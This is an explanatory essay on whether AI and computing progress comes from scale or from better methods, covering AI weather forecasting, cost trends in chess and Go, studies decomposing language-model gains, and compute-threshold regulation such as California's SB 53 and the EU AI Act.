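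The AI models do worse than physics-based models on some forecasts. Wang and colleagues found that AIGFS predicted hurricanes' paths better than the physics-based model did, but their strength somewhat worse. In *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model in three of the four months tested, but in July it did much worse at predicting the large-scale circulation over southern Brazil. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, describes a study published in May 2026 in which the physics-based model did consistently better than three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

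The savings also leave out the resources used for training, as Daryl Kleist, a NOAA modeling official, pointed out in a 2025 CBS News report, *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*. But NOAA only has to train a model occasionally, and AIGFS makes four forecasts a day, so those resources are spread over many forecasts.

More fundamentally, the AI models depend on computing power for their data. DeepMind trained GraphCast on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon. ECMWF produced this reconstruction by combining old observations with physical simulation. Kleist said that much of the AI models' skill comes from training on data of this kind. Physical simulation also helps provide the starting point for each new forecast, because observations alone leave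 gaps. The AI models thus broke the old link between accuracy and the computing power needed for a forecast, but they relied on decades of earlier computation to do it.

That dependence may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns directly from measurements by satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other instruments, and starts its forecasts from them. It makes forecasts in real time but so far uses only a limited part of the available observations. Meanwhile, NOAA says it is still buying supercomputing for its operational forecasts, with Google Cloud as the primary provider.

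## What the claim means for costs, AI scaling and regulation

If each equal gain in performance takes ten times as much computing power as the last, the cost of progress depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. Under Moore's Law, computing power per dollar grows tenfold in a little under seven years, so an organization with a flat budget gets one such gain in that time. In chess, the gain would be 242 Elo points, or about 36 a year. If computing power per dollar doubled only every four years, the same gain would take 13 years. If it stopped growing, the owner of a $1 million system would have to spend $10 million for the next gain and $100 million for the one after.

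Thompson, Ge and Manso expect progress in many fields to slow as Moore's Law breaks down, because few buyers will accept costs that rise exponentially. How soon buyers give up depends on what the gains are worth to them, and oil companies have a much stronger reason to keep paying than chess programmers do. The paper cites an average cost of $650 million for an offshore well, so an oil company could buy a very large computer and recover the money by avoiding a single dry well.

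### What happened to costs in chess and Go

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* has cost data only for chess and Go. The cost of chess systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell, but chess programs kept getting stronger on cheaper machines. The cost of Go systems peaked in 2008, when MoGo's programmers ran it on supercomputers in the hope of beating a professional, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. Costs therefore rose when a team wanted to beat a famous human player.

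The paper's price figures also suggest that long-run spending was fairly flat. They imply that computing power per dollar grew about 48% a year in chess and 117% in Go. (The paper calls the Go figure a fall in cost, but a cost can't fall by more than 100%.) The computing power that programs used grew more slowly, by 38% a year in chess and 95% in Go. If both sets of figures cover the same periods, the cost of a typical system fell by 7% to 10% a year on average, despite the peaks.

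Thompson, Ge and Manso infer that costs rose by orders of magnitude for weather, proteins and oil because computing power grew faster than Moore's Law. If computing prices had fallen in line with Moore's Law, NOAA's spending would have grown about 7% a year. That estimate is rough, because they found that no published price index came close to fitting the systems whose costs they knew.

AI developers have so far been willing to pay for more computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Performance per dollar of NVIDIA's data center chips grew only about 41% a year, so spending on the largest training runs must have risen roughly 3.5-fold a year.

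*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes an argument similar to the one from 2022. If a developer has the same resources every year and efficiency never improves, its accumulated computing power grows only in proportion to time, so the first tenfold increase takes until year 10 and the next until year 100. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a rate earlier researchers measured for image recognition, each tenfold increase eventually takes about four and a half years. The cost argument must therefore include better methods as well as cheaper chips.

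### How much of language models' progress came from scale

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Then they fitted this equation:

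log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the company effect captures what one developer does better than others. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2.

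Large models also tend to be recent and to come from particular companies, so the factors overlap. To account for this, a Shapley decomposition adds scale, period and company to the regression in all six possible orders and averages how much each one raises R². Scale explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Depending on the models included, company effects explained 14% to 34% and shared progress 3% to 10%, leaving a remainder of 32% to 47%. Like the 2022 figures of 49% to 94%, these are shares of variance, not of progress.

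Mertens and colleagues also calculated something closer to a share of progress. They compared the best model in their earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Scale accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They similarly compared two small models that just pass a score of 15%, Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best models: score rises from 30% to 85% | Small models: score rises from 17% to 18% |
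|---|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, scale alone accounts for more than the total gain. For the small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in training compute. Some of that saving may be offset by computing power used elsewhere, because company methods include using a larger model to help train a small one.

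The frontier result depends heavily on the two models compared. Training compute rises about 5,000-fold between them, although they came out only 19 months apart. If it had grown fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 13-fold. Llama 2 is a low starting point, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. The comparison therefore partly measures the difference between Meta's budget and OpenAI's.

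The end point is also uncertain, because Mertens and colleagues had only outside estimates of training compute for large proprietary models. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 operations. If the true figure were a tenth of that, scale's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 scored so far below the equation's prediction. Scale remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues excluded all models with such estimates.

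They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the computing power used for that reasoning. But by then the frontier models were reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, puts GPT-4.5 at 2.09, behind OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 at 2.28. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

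### Methods that pay off only at scale

Thompson co-authored a 2024 estimate that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, again including Thompson, tried to find the sources of that gain. They replaced the components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more computing power it needed to predict text equally well.

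Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together they produced a 7.9-fold saving, although multiplying their individual savings would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the savings in computing power grow with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and about 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, the gap grew to 352-fold.

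The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing the training budget better between model size and training text. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, and by 2023 correcting this was worth a factor of 3.7. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude in that total, or 88%.

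The figure of 352 is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and an LSTM with better settings might have narrowed the gap. The reconstruction also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

Some of that may come from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of data sets and methods from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. So progress at small scale may have been faster than the work on model design suggests.

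If methods and computing power reinforce each other, limits on computing power would also slow the discovery of better methods, because a researcher without a large computer would not notice that a method works well at scale. Gundlach and colleagues reach the same conclusion and list regulation among the possible limits.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start with a deliberately extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Better methods help only until A reaches T, so if T stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too. They accept that past progress favored large scale, but say researchers may have found methods suited to it because they expected computing power to keep growing. If computing power had been fixed, researchers might have looked for methods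 that make better use of small training runs, as some university labs do.

The existing data can't show which of these explanations is right, because computing power never stopped growing. A cap on computing power would stifle the development of better methods under one explanation, but redirect the search for them under the other.

How much scale-dependence matters also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models improves in efficiency by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those of a few months earlier. Scale changes little in a few months, so their measurements would exaggerate progress only slightly.

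### Anthropic's account and what the disagreement is about

*AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes instead that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of a 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. According to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer (quoted in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

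The estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues falls in between. They model capability as k · log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe so that better methods could not distort k. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. With training compute held fixed, the gain would have been about 0.3 units, or slightly more than half. But k differs so much between the three families that the fixed-compute gain could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

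Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as algorithmic progress because it also reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. Counting only better model designs gives a much smaller figure.

The claim's implications also depend on whether the aim is to match an old model or to beat the best one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Even with such a rapid fall, scale can still be the main driver of progress at the frontier, and Mertens and colleagues found both patterns in the same data.

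"Compute" can mean the computing power used in one training run or all the computing power a company uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. Those experiments produce better methods, which is how Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

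People also disagree about how much computing power the leading models used. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. If outsiders also overestimate other companies' computing power, they attribute to scale some progress that came from better methods. This error could particularly affect the results of Mertens and colleagues, because their most important data point is an outside estimate. Their data also end before Anthropic released its first model of 2026.

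### Regulating AI through computing power

Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computing power is important to AI and that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large data centers are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips, and regulators can count chips and operations. Code and data have these properties to a lesser degree.

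Sastry and colleagues base their case for the importance of computing power on scaling laws and Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that exploit more computation win in the long run. Their reference list has no entry under Thompson. The 2022 paper is also missing from the reference lists of Cunningham and colleagues and of Mertens and colleagues, although Thompson co-wrote the Mertens study. Nothing in these texts suggests that the paper influenced the case for regulating compute.

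If the paper's logarithmic relationship between computing power and performance held for AI, a rule that cut training compute to a tenth would lower performance by the same amount however large the original budget. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, a model that would have scored 80% would score about 65%. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a tenfold cut equals about eight months of progress at the recent pace. If the cap stayed fixed while uncapped training compute grew fivefold a year, the performance gap would widen by the same amount again every 17 months.

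Under such a rule, a developer that secretly used twice the permitted computing power would gain only 0.3 of a step, so inspectors would not need very precise measurements.

Better methods are a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. The table shows how long they take to cut the computation needed for a given capability from 10^26 operations to 10^25, at several estimated rates of progress.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the training compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
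|---|---|---|
| The 2024 estimate that Gundlach and colleagues examined | about 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

Growing budgets, by contrast, push more models over the compute threshold. But that is little help if developers can build frontier models without crossing the threshold, as Anthropic did.

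California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the year's Claude models would fall outside that definition if Kaplan's figure covers all their training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold and can change the threshold. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

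Some newer proposals would replace the threshold for single training runs with a broader limit. For example, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the total compute companies use to improve capabilities. The limit would cover the experiments that produce better methods, but regulators would have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

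OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training shapes its behavior. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better methods and data as well as more computing power, so a limit based on it would not weaken as methods improve, unlike a limit set at a fixed number of operations. But as Kaplan points out, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.
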